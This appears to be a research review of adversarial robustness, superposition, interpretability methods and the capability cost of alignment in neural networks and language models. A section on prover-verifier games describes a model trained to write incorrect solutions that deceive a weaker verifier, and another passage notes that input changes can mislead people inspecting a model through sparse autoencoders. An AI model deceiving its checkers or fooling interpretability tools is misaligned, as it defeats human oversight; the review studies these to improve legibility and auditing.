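Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness by how far an attacker can change the feature itself, whichever network uses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. Widening a network should therefore help if overlap is the problem and the network does not fill the extra space with new features, but it should do little if the fragile patterns are in the data. More width removed the vulnerability in the toy networks, but a wider final layer made almost no difference in the image classifiers.

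The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are easier to explain with non-robust features than with overlapping ones. Suppose an attack makes a network classify an image as a dog by slightly raising its features for wheels and grass, which overlap with "dog". A new network trained on such images would learn to associate wheels and grass with dogs, which would not help it recognise real dogs. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks contain combinations of useful features. This is possible, because the best attack also raises the target feature itself. In the ℓ2 example with 100 overlapping features, half of the 0.71 shift comes from the target's own feature. But nobody has shown that the networks trained on relabelled images learned from this part of the attack.

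Features may also overlap for reasons other than lack of space. *Feature Purification* (2020) proposes that ordinary training leaves small mixtures of many features in a network's weights, and proves for a simplified network that adversarial training removes them. If the mixtures are a by-product of training, a network could lose them without storing fewer features, and robustness would conflict less with capability than Gorton and Lewis suggest.

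To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change how much a trained classifier's features overlap, while keeping the features themselves and the training data the same, and then attack the classifier. Nobody has yet found a way to do this in a real network. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that features with a single clear meaning improved performance with noisy inputs, wrong training labels and unfamiliar kinds of data, but none of these is a deliberate attack. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but it remains unresolved how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

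## Are robust models easier to interpret?

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns that people cannot see. The network may then use patterns that people recognise, and its workings may be simpler. Pictures of what image classifiers respond to look much clearer for robust classifiers than for ordinary ones. There is less evidence that these pictures help anyone understand the classifier. The first controlled comparison of circuits in robust and ordinary language models appeared only in September 2026.

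### What robust classifiers respond to

The simplest saliency maps show the input gradient, which measures how much the loss changes with small changes to each pixel. Tsipras and colleagues drew these maps for images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The maps looked like random noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other features that matter to people, even though the researchers had only clipped extreme values and rescaled the maps.

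They also attacked the networks with much larger changes than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget was 4.7, about 15 times the training budget. Attacking an ordinary network gave a noisy version of the original picture. Attacking a robust network often gave a picture that looked like another class, which shows what features the network uses to identify that class.

Tsipras and colleagues' explanation is that people don't notice small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore those changes responds to images a little more like a person does. They called these experiments exploratory and judged the pictures by eye.

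Ilyas and colleagues found similar evidence when they rebuilt images from network features. Images rebuilt from a robust network's features resembled the images whose features they copied, while those rebuilt from an ordinary network's features still looked more like the random images they started from. An ordinary network's last layer can therefore represent two images almost identically even when they look quite different to a person.

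Other training methods also give clearer maps. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that found such maps in networks trained to have small gradients and those with a limit on how quickly their output can change. All of these methods restrict how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input.

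### Why the maps become clearer

Suppose one linear classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels and another puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel. An attacker who can change every pixel by ε can shift the first classifier's output by 10ε but the second's by only ε. If both fit the data equally well, training against this ℓ∞ attacker favours the second, whose saliency map highlights only one pixel.

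Near an input x, a nonlinear network f behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the gradient ∇f(x). A small ℓ∞ attack of size ε can therefore shift the output by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem about two-layer binary classifiers in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

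The training they studied minimises the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one for how far an attacker could shift the outputs and one for large weights. They let the numbers of examples and neurons grow while the attack budget and the weight penalty shrink at suitable rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, training selects one that minimises

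$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\big]+\alpha\,[f]$$

Here [f] measures how large a network's weights must be to represent f, and α is the ratio of the weight penalty to the attack budget. ℓ1 penalties tend to produce many zeros, so the gradient should be zero at many inputs, and near the decision boundary it should depend on only a few pixels.

Whether adversarial training makes gradients sparser depends on the norm that limits the attack. The weights of both classifiers in the example have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can shift either output by up to ε, and training against that attacker favours neither. In Lunk and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, training against ℓ∞ attacks made the gradients sparser, but training against ℓ2 attacks did not. Even with small ℓ∞ budgets, the gradients were sparser while standard accuracy was about the same as after ordinary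 training, so sparser gradients need not reduce accuracy much.

One of Lunk and colleagues' measures, the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, could be misleading. With a threshold of 0.01, shrinking all 100 weights in the example from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise this share from 0% to 100%, although the map would look the same after rescaling. But they also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size, and that rose too.

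The theorem does not fully explain the experimental results. It covers a variant of adversarial training in the limit as the budget goes to zero, where the gradient penalty matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest loss. With cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, the theorem's assumptions allow only one best classifier, so the limit is the same with or without the penalty, whether or not that classifier's gradients are sparse. The penalty does affect the result when the budget is above zero, but the evidence for that case comes from experiments.

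Sparsity also cannot fully explain why the maps are readable. Noack and colleagues got clearer maps from networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, but such training did not increase sparsity in the experiments of Lunk and colleagues. A theorem from Ilyas and colleagues suggests another reason. In their model with normally distributed classes, ℓ2 adversarial training can turn the gradient towards the line between the two class means.

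In their two-feature model, described earlier, the class means differ mostly in the first feature, but the most accurate classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the second, 79° from the line between the means. Adversarial training reduces this angle to 35°. If the features were two pixels, the most accurate classifier's gradient map would highlight the pixel that hardly differs between the average images of the two classes.

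### Is a clear map a correct one?

A saliency map that highlights only a few pixels looks clear even if those pixels don't determine the model's answer. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) therefore measures clarity and correctness separately. It compares ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added step that slightly blurs their internal features.

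They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel matters equally and close to 1 when a few pixels dominate. To test faithfulness, they removed the pixels ranked highest in a map and recorded how quickly accuracy fell, with a faster fall giving a higher score. They also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

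| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Rating: enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating: trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Standard accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
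| Standard accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training made the gradient maps much sparser but no more faithful. Across three datasets and two kinds of gradient map, it raised faithfulness in three of six cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two. These comparisons are uncertain because missing pixels may affect two networks differently, however good their maps are.

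People preferred the maps from robust networks. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the version with blurring as the easiest to understand, 27% chose plain adversarial training and 15% chose the ordinary network. But the study measured only impressions. It did not test whether participants understood a network by asking them to predict what it would do or spot its mistakes. Participants' trust was also about a point higher for networks that were ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

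A trustworthy map should also stay much the same when the input barely changes. The maps of ordinary networks can fail this test. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that completely alter a network's saliency map without changing its prediction. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps more stable when random noise was added to images.

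Stability got worse on another measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the network's output scores. On CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better). Bhusal and colleagues see this as a cost of adversarial training. The increase may be partly due to the measure itself, since a robust network's scores change less by design, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio.

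Stability does not make a map correct either. Chen and colleagues point out that a map can stay the same under attack while the network relies on a misleading part of the image. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass behind them. Grass is still visible after a small change to every pixel, so adversarial training does not penalise the network for using it.

### Can an explanation be both faithful and readable?

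Ilyas and colleagues argue that no method can give a good explanation of a network that depends on non-robust features. A faithful explanation has to show the features the network uses, even if people cannot make sense of them. Leaving those features out would make the explanation readable but unfaithful.

Suppose an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a cat, and an ordinary network classifies it as a deer. A map that correctly shows the faint pattern that changed the answer looks like noise, while a map that traces the cat's outline is easy to read but does not explain the answer.

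On this view, methods that clean up saliency maps can make them less faithful to the network. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradients. Noack and colleagues used 50 copies, then set small values to zero. The resulting maps look cleaner, but some of the removed detail may have affected the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a readable and faithful explanation depends on how the network was trained, and that training has to include human assumptions about which patterns the network should use.

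The argument's weak point is its claim that people cannot understand fragile patterns. As Springer and colleagues suggested, some of these patterns may belong to visible objects, like the texture of a dog's nose. People might understand such a pattern once someone isolated and enlarged it, even if they could not see it in the photograph. The argument is strongest for patterns with no link to anything people recognise, but nobody knows what share of fragile patterns are like that.

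The argument also shows only that removing fragile patterns is necessary for a faithful and readable explanation, not that it is enough. A robust network may still combine recognisable patterns in ways too complicated to follow. A saliency map cannot show this, because it describes how the output responds to the input and not the steps in between.

### Circuits in a robust language model

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) studied those steps by training copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. All the copies started from the same point and received the same billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order. One had ordinary training, while the others also trained on attacks that slightly changed the lists of numbers representing the tokens. An attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust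 copy and by 1.64 in the ordinary one.

The main test was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Both models gave the right name more than 99% of the time, so any difference in their circuits was not simply due to one being worse at the task.

Elimadi first trained sparse autoencoders on a layer near the end of each model. The autoencoder for the robust model had a 2.7% lower reconstruction error, and 1,196 of its features were active on the task, compared with 1,612 for the ordinary model. By these measures the robust model was simpler.

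The next step was to find the circuits. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and other components. Elimadi ranked them by their estimated effect on the task and kept only the most important. The remaining connections carried the signals they would have carried if the two names had been swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal behaviour that this restores:

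$$F=\frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

Y is how strongly the model favours the correct name. If Y is 3 for the full model, −3 for the model with swapped names and 2.4 for the circuit, then faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 90%. The table shows the smallest circuit that reached each level of faithfulness, among the sizes Elimadi tested.

| Faithfulness | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, robust model |
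|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model's circuit was much smaller when it had to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour. Three other models that passed Elimadi's checks for robustness needed 1,000 or 2,000 connections to reproduce 90% of the behaviour and 2,000 to reproduce 95%. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 connections at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the other needed 4,000 and 8,000.

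These ratios make the difference look larger than it is. With 1,000 connections, the robust circuit was 91% faithful and the ordinary one 87%. The ordinary circuit then improved slowly, needing 4,000 connections to reach 90%. The robust circuit reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell to 92% with 4,000, probably because some of the added connections worked against the correct answer. It stayed above 95% only with 8,000 or more connections, half as many as the ordinary circuit needed to reach that level.

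The ordinary model's advantage at 70% is less reliable, because in the pair trained on different text, the robust model had the smaller circuit at that level too. A circuit that restores only 70% of the behaviour also leaves out much of what an auditor would want to explain.

The robust model used 26% fewer active features, but at 85% faithfulness the two models' circuits were the same size, so the number of active features did not predict circuit size. Less superposition might explain the simpler features, though Elimadi did not directly measure how much the features overlapped. Even the smaller circuits are hard for a person to check, because about 3% of the total is still 1,000 connections.

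The gain came with a loss of ability that did not show up on the main task. On a second task, the models completed phrases like "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where the last two digits should be higher than 32. The score was the probability given to later years minus the probability given to all others. The ordinary model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and scores fell steadily as models became more robust. At 95% faithfulness, the robust model's circuit was smaller on this task as well, but this may be because a weaker ability needs a smaller circuit.

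### Does training for interpretability bring robustness?

If robust networks have readable gradients, training a network to have readable gradients might make it robust. Noack and colleagues tested this by adding two terms to the ordinary loss. One rewards the network when its gradient for the correct class points in the same direction as a chosen target map. The other keeps that gradient small.

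They took the best target maps from an adversarially trained network and cleaned them with SmoothGrad. For comparison, they also used uncleaned maps, maps from an ordinary network, and maps with scrambled pixels. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with a 40-step PGD attack in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Under attack, 4/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
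| Adversarial (ℓ2 budget 80/255) | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Target: scrambled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Target: cleaned maps, ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Target: uncleaned maps, robust network | 85.4% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| Target: cleaned maps, robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |

Most of the robustness at 4/255 came from keeping gradients small, since even scrambled maps gave 29.2%. Meaningful maps added 17 points. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each target map. Robustness fell as they scrambled more pixels, even though the gradients also became smaller, so gradient size cannot explain the whole effect.

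But the useful maps came from a network that was already robust. Cleaned maps from an ordinary network worked no better than scrambled ones, so the new network may partly have copied the robustness of the network that supplied the maps. Noack and colleagues reply that copying cannot fully explain the result, because cleaning the robust network's maps raised accuracy under perturbations of size 8/255 from 8.2% to 14.3%. They do not present the method as a practical defence. It requires adversarial training first, and on CIFAR-10 the resulting network is both less accurate and less robust than the adversarially trained one.

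Chen and colleagues trained networks for robustness and interpretability together. Their method penalises a network if an attack changes its prediction or saliency map, or if the map strays from regions that should matter, such as the object itself. They report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time. Since the method also trains on attacked images, the gain does not come from better explanations alone. Removing any part of the training made either the predictions less robust or the explanations worse.

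Interpretability can also mean that each internal feature represents one thing. *Beyond Interpretability* tests whether such features help when the data are poor. The experiments start with a ResNet-18 trained on unlabeled images. Either a sparse autoencoder or a change to the original training separates its features, and a simple classifier then learns from them.

With correct labels on a 100-class version of ImageNet, mixed features gave 66.8% accuracy and the two kinds of separated features gave 66.2% and 66.7%. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, mixed features gave 34.4% and separated features gave 45.9% and 48.1%. Separated features also helped when the test images contained random noise, and the benefit increased with the noise. Robustness to noise is different from resistance to attack.

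The tools that separate features may also be open to attack. Elimadi cites a study in which small changes to the input altered the concepts that a sparse autoencoder identified but hardly changed the language model's activations. An attacker could then mislead the person inspecting a model without changing what the model does.

The benefits of separated features also depend on the noise. *Beyond Interpretability* illustrates this with a toy case in which two features compete for one dimension. The network can store x₁ alone, which has a clear meaning, or the mixture x₁ − x₂. If the task is to tell which feature is stronger and the labels are correct, the mixture separates the classes better because it contains information about both features. Wrong labels harm the mixture more, and storing x₁ alone works better once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong.

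## What does interpretability cost in capability?

Explaining a finished model does not affect its performance, but the explanation may be wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) pointed out that an explanation that always matched a model could replace it, so a simpler one must be wrong on some inputs. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start, usually by restricting its form, for example to a short list of rules. With unlimited data, the best model that obeys such a restriction can at most equal the best model overall, and the size of any gap depends on the task.

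### The dispute over simple models

Rudin disputed the assumption, common among researchers, that interpretable models must be less accurate. She called it a myth, particularly for structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning). One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but according to Rudin, a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes is equally accurate.

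Later comparisons mostly support her, with exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven structured datasets, with scores of up to 1. On five of them, the better of two simple models (a decision tree and a logistic regression) came within 0.05 of the best opaque model. On the other two, it was 0.10 and 0.19 behind. A neural network designed to be interpretable narrowed those two gaps to 0.06 and less than 0.01. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin. Interpretability can also require more computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train across 216 datasets.

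These results do not carry over directly to images and language. A column such as "number of past crimes" is a useful feature that somebody defined before training began. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture shows a dog, so a network has to build its own features from thousands of pixels, and those features are what people find hard to understand. Words have meanings of their own, but what they imply depends on the surrounding text. Rudin accepted that deep learning performs much better in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she argued that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

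### Predicting through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models fall between these cases. The network builds its own features from pixels but must turn them into human-named concepts before giving an answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an image network to have one neuron per concept and trained each neuron to match human labels. The later layers receive only those neurons' outputs. They trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

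| Training | Bird species, share wrong | Knee grade, typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Bottleneck, concepts and answer learned together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, concepts learned first | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Concepts learned as an extra task, no bottleneck | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase errors, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. It also matched the standard model with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, it raised the error rate by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Learning the concepts reduced errors on both tasks, as the last row shows, so the loss on birds came from having to base the answer on those concepts alone.

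Even a bottleneck model's accuracy may not come entirely from its concepts. In an experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the true values of three concepts were enough to predict the label 74.5% of the time, but a model using its own concept predictions was right 95.9% of the time. The predictions are continuous scores, so they can carry extra information. A person might read scores of 0.71 and 0.74 as both meaning "probably present", while the network uses the difference to separate two classes. Someone who reads the scores only as statements about the concepts would then misunderstand the model.

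Some developers recover accuracy by adding neurons that bypass the concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything people can understand. Choosing better concepts avoids this problem. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that a small set of selected concepts matched the accuracy of an opaque model on most of six image datasets, came within two points on two, and did better on a set of flowers. The loss of accuracy therefore depends largely on whether a person or program can find a sufficient set of concepts. Finding one is much harder for a language model, which has to handle almost any subject.

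### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Another way to make a language model interpretable is to limit its connections and let it learn its own concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many other neurons or combine many concepts.

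They measured interpretability by the size of the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they did the following:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron or other single channel through which the model passes information.
2. Fix each switched-off node at its average value over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the input.
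3. Train the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model, which has no limit on its number of nonzero weights, when both had the same loss on ordinary Python code. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since performance fell sharply when they disabled only the circuit.

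The circuit for closing quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to determine the matching closing mark.

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but increases the model's loss. This gives a Pareto frontier between capability and interpretability. Widening the model moves the frontier, and if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, both improve. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others with 10,000 nonzero weights, or 10 per neuron. If both sides grow to 4,000 neurons, the same 10,000 weights average only 2.5 per neuron, so each neuron is easier to understand. Training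 can also choose those 10,000 connections from 16 million possible ones instead of 1 million, which lets the model fit the data better.

The trade-off at a given size can therefore be avoided, but only with much more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. If the dense model cost $10,000 to train, the sparse one would cost $1 million to $10 million. On the same budget, the sparse model would be far less capable. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the computation needed, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, in a survey of the field called *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still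 described this as a challenge.

Circuit size is also only a rough measure of understanding. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

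### Can people understand single weights?

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined single weights across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

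In repeated tests on new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had a rule that reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for another dense model. (The 12% to 31% in the study's abstract comes from a looser count.) Sparsity helps, but in every model at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Some may have had one that the method could not express, because the rules could refer to particular words but not to their meaning. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

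### Do neurons with one meaning help or hurt?

If superposition makes a network more capable, giving every neuron a single meaning should make it less capable. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) goes further and proposes to improve performance by discouraging single-meaning neurons. When such a neuron responds to an input, the method trains the earlier layers to activate it less and the later layers to work without it. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) argues for encouraging these neurons instead.

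Experiments with toy networks suggest that how much interpretability reduces capability depends on the data. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that when each input contains only a few features, a network can have many more single-meaning neurons and perform just as well. Several solutions have the same loss, so making the network more interpretable only requires training to reach one with more of these neurons. Adding neurons also increased the number with a single meaning, but required more computation.

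In real language models, an apparent gain in interpretability with no loss of capability can be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier design, SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. More neurons then had a clear meaning, and the model performed as well as before. But the weaker neurons still carried faint mixtures of features, which a later step in the network amplified again. Part of the reason performance held up may be that the network had kept its superposition in a less visible place.

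Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, prevented that by switching the weaker neurons off completely. Their small language model, trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active neurons in each layer stay on for each token. GPT-4o-mini described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used its description to guess which new examples would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

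The dense model with the same loss had only 1,024 neurons per layer, so sparsity required eight times as many. Korznikov and colleagues give a more favourable figure. They fitted the loss to M, the width of the layers, and K, the number of active neurons:

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

By this formula, a model needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when K is cut from 64 to 8. But this compares two sparse models and doesn't account for the change from a dense model to a sparse one. The extra width also adds computation, since the model has to calculate the responses of all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight. In this model, as in those of Gao and colleagues, neurons could be made clearer without raising the loss, but only by making the network larger.

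### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

People can also try to understand a language model by reading the reasoning it writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging solutions from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

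To keep the solutions readable, they trained the model, called the prover, together with a verifier that had used about a thousand times less computation in its initial training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In one it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the other for incorrect solutions that do so.

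The deceptive role exposes the verifier's weaknesses, which the next round of training corrects. After several rounds, people could judge the prover's honest solutions about as well as those from before training. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as one trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively.

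Kirchner and colleagues warned that this result may be too pessimistic, because the same text had to serve both as the model's working and as a proof for the reader. Kim and Lee separated these roles by training one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model could check them. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs. The gap between that model and the other two may be exaggerated, since it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

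A separate translator solves the problem for a reader who only wants to check an answer, because a clear proof is enough for that, however the model found the answer. But the proof does not show how the model reached the answer, so it is less useful to someone looking for hidden objectives or unreliable methods. Like any explanation of a finished model, the translation preserves performance because it leaves the original reasoning unchanged.

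### Has interpretability made models more capable?

In a few documented cases, interpretability has improved capability because it helped people find something they could correct. Rudin worked on a system to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair reports and accounting records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, different algorithms differed by at most 1%. But by interpreting the results, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Correcting these improved predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful features.

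Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrects some of the concepts that a bottleneck model had predicted wrongly, such as a bone spur that is not there. The corrections made the final predictions substantially more accurate than those of a standard model, but the gain depends on an expert being available for each case.

For sparse transformers, the closest example is the discovery of a flaw. Gao and colleagues found that one model determines how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This error occurred in that model and in dense models of similar capability. They did not report using the discovery to build a better model.

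## What does making a language model safe cost in capability?

The alignment tax is what developers give up to make a language model safe or aligned, much as a classifier can lose accuracy when it is made robust. According to Wiktionary, the term first appeared in a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum lists a 2017 page by Yudkowsky about the extra development time that alignment requires.

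### Three kinds of tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, divides the costs of aligning a model into three. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the extra effort and expense, such as researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a trained model well enough to release it. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar split into performance, cost and date.

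Leike suggests measuring the performance tax as extra computation. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. Leike gives 40%, which counts the first answer as extra. This measure is easy to convert into money, but it works only if more attempts can make up for the lost performance.

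The other two taxes differed in size for InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The final stage of its training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike roughly guesses that the whole development cost, including staff and raters, was 5–20% of GPT-3's. The process took about nine months the first time. By late 2022, OpenAI could reuse enough code and data to produce a fairly good model within three months.

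### Early measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a very light form of alignment. They left the model unchanged and put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each question. On two programming tests, this prompt made small models noticeably worse but improved the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On a test of predicting missing words, it slightly lowered scores at every size, though the question's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

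InstructGPT used a stronger one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the method has three steps:

1. Train the model on answers that people have written.
2. Have people rank several of the model's answers to each prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
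3. Train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks, including two on reading comprehension, one on common sense and one on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing in text like GPT-3's original training data, so that the model was trained both to raise the reward and to keep predicting ordinary text well. The resulting model overtook GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model was simpler but worked less well. It reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

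These losses came with a large gain in usefulness. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, so it was not a test of training a model to refuse.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models for harmlessness and found that the effect on capability depended on model size. Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained only the question, and as well as before when it also included worked examples. RLHF probably helped these models understand what the question required, since worked examples convey that too. It also improved the programming scores of models that had already been trained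 on code.

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less when they learn something new. They warn that experiments on small models alone could give a misleading picture of how much capability models lose through alignment.

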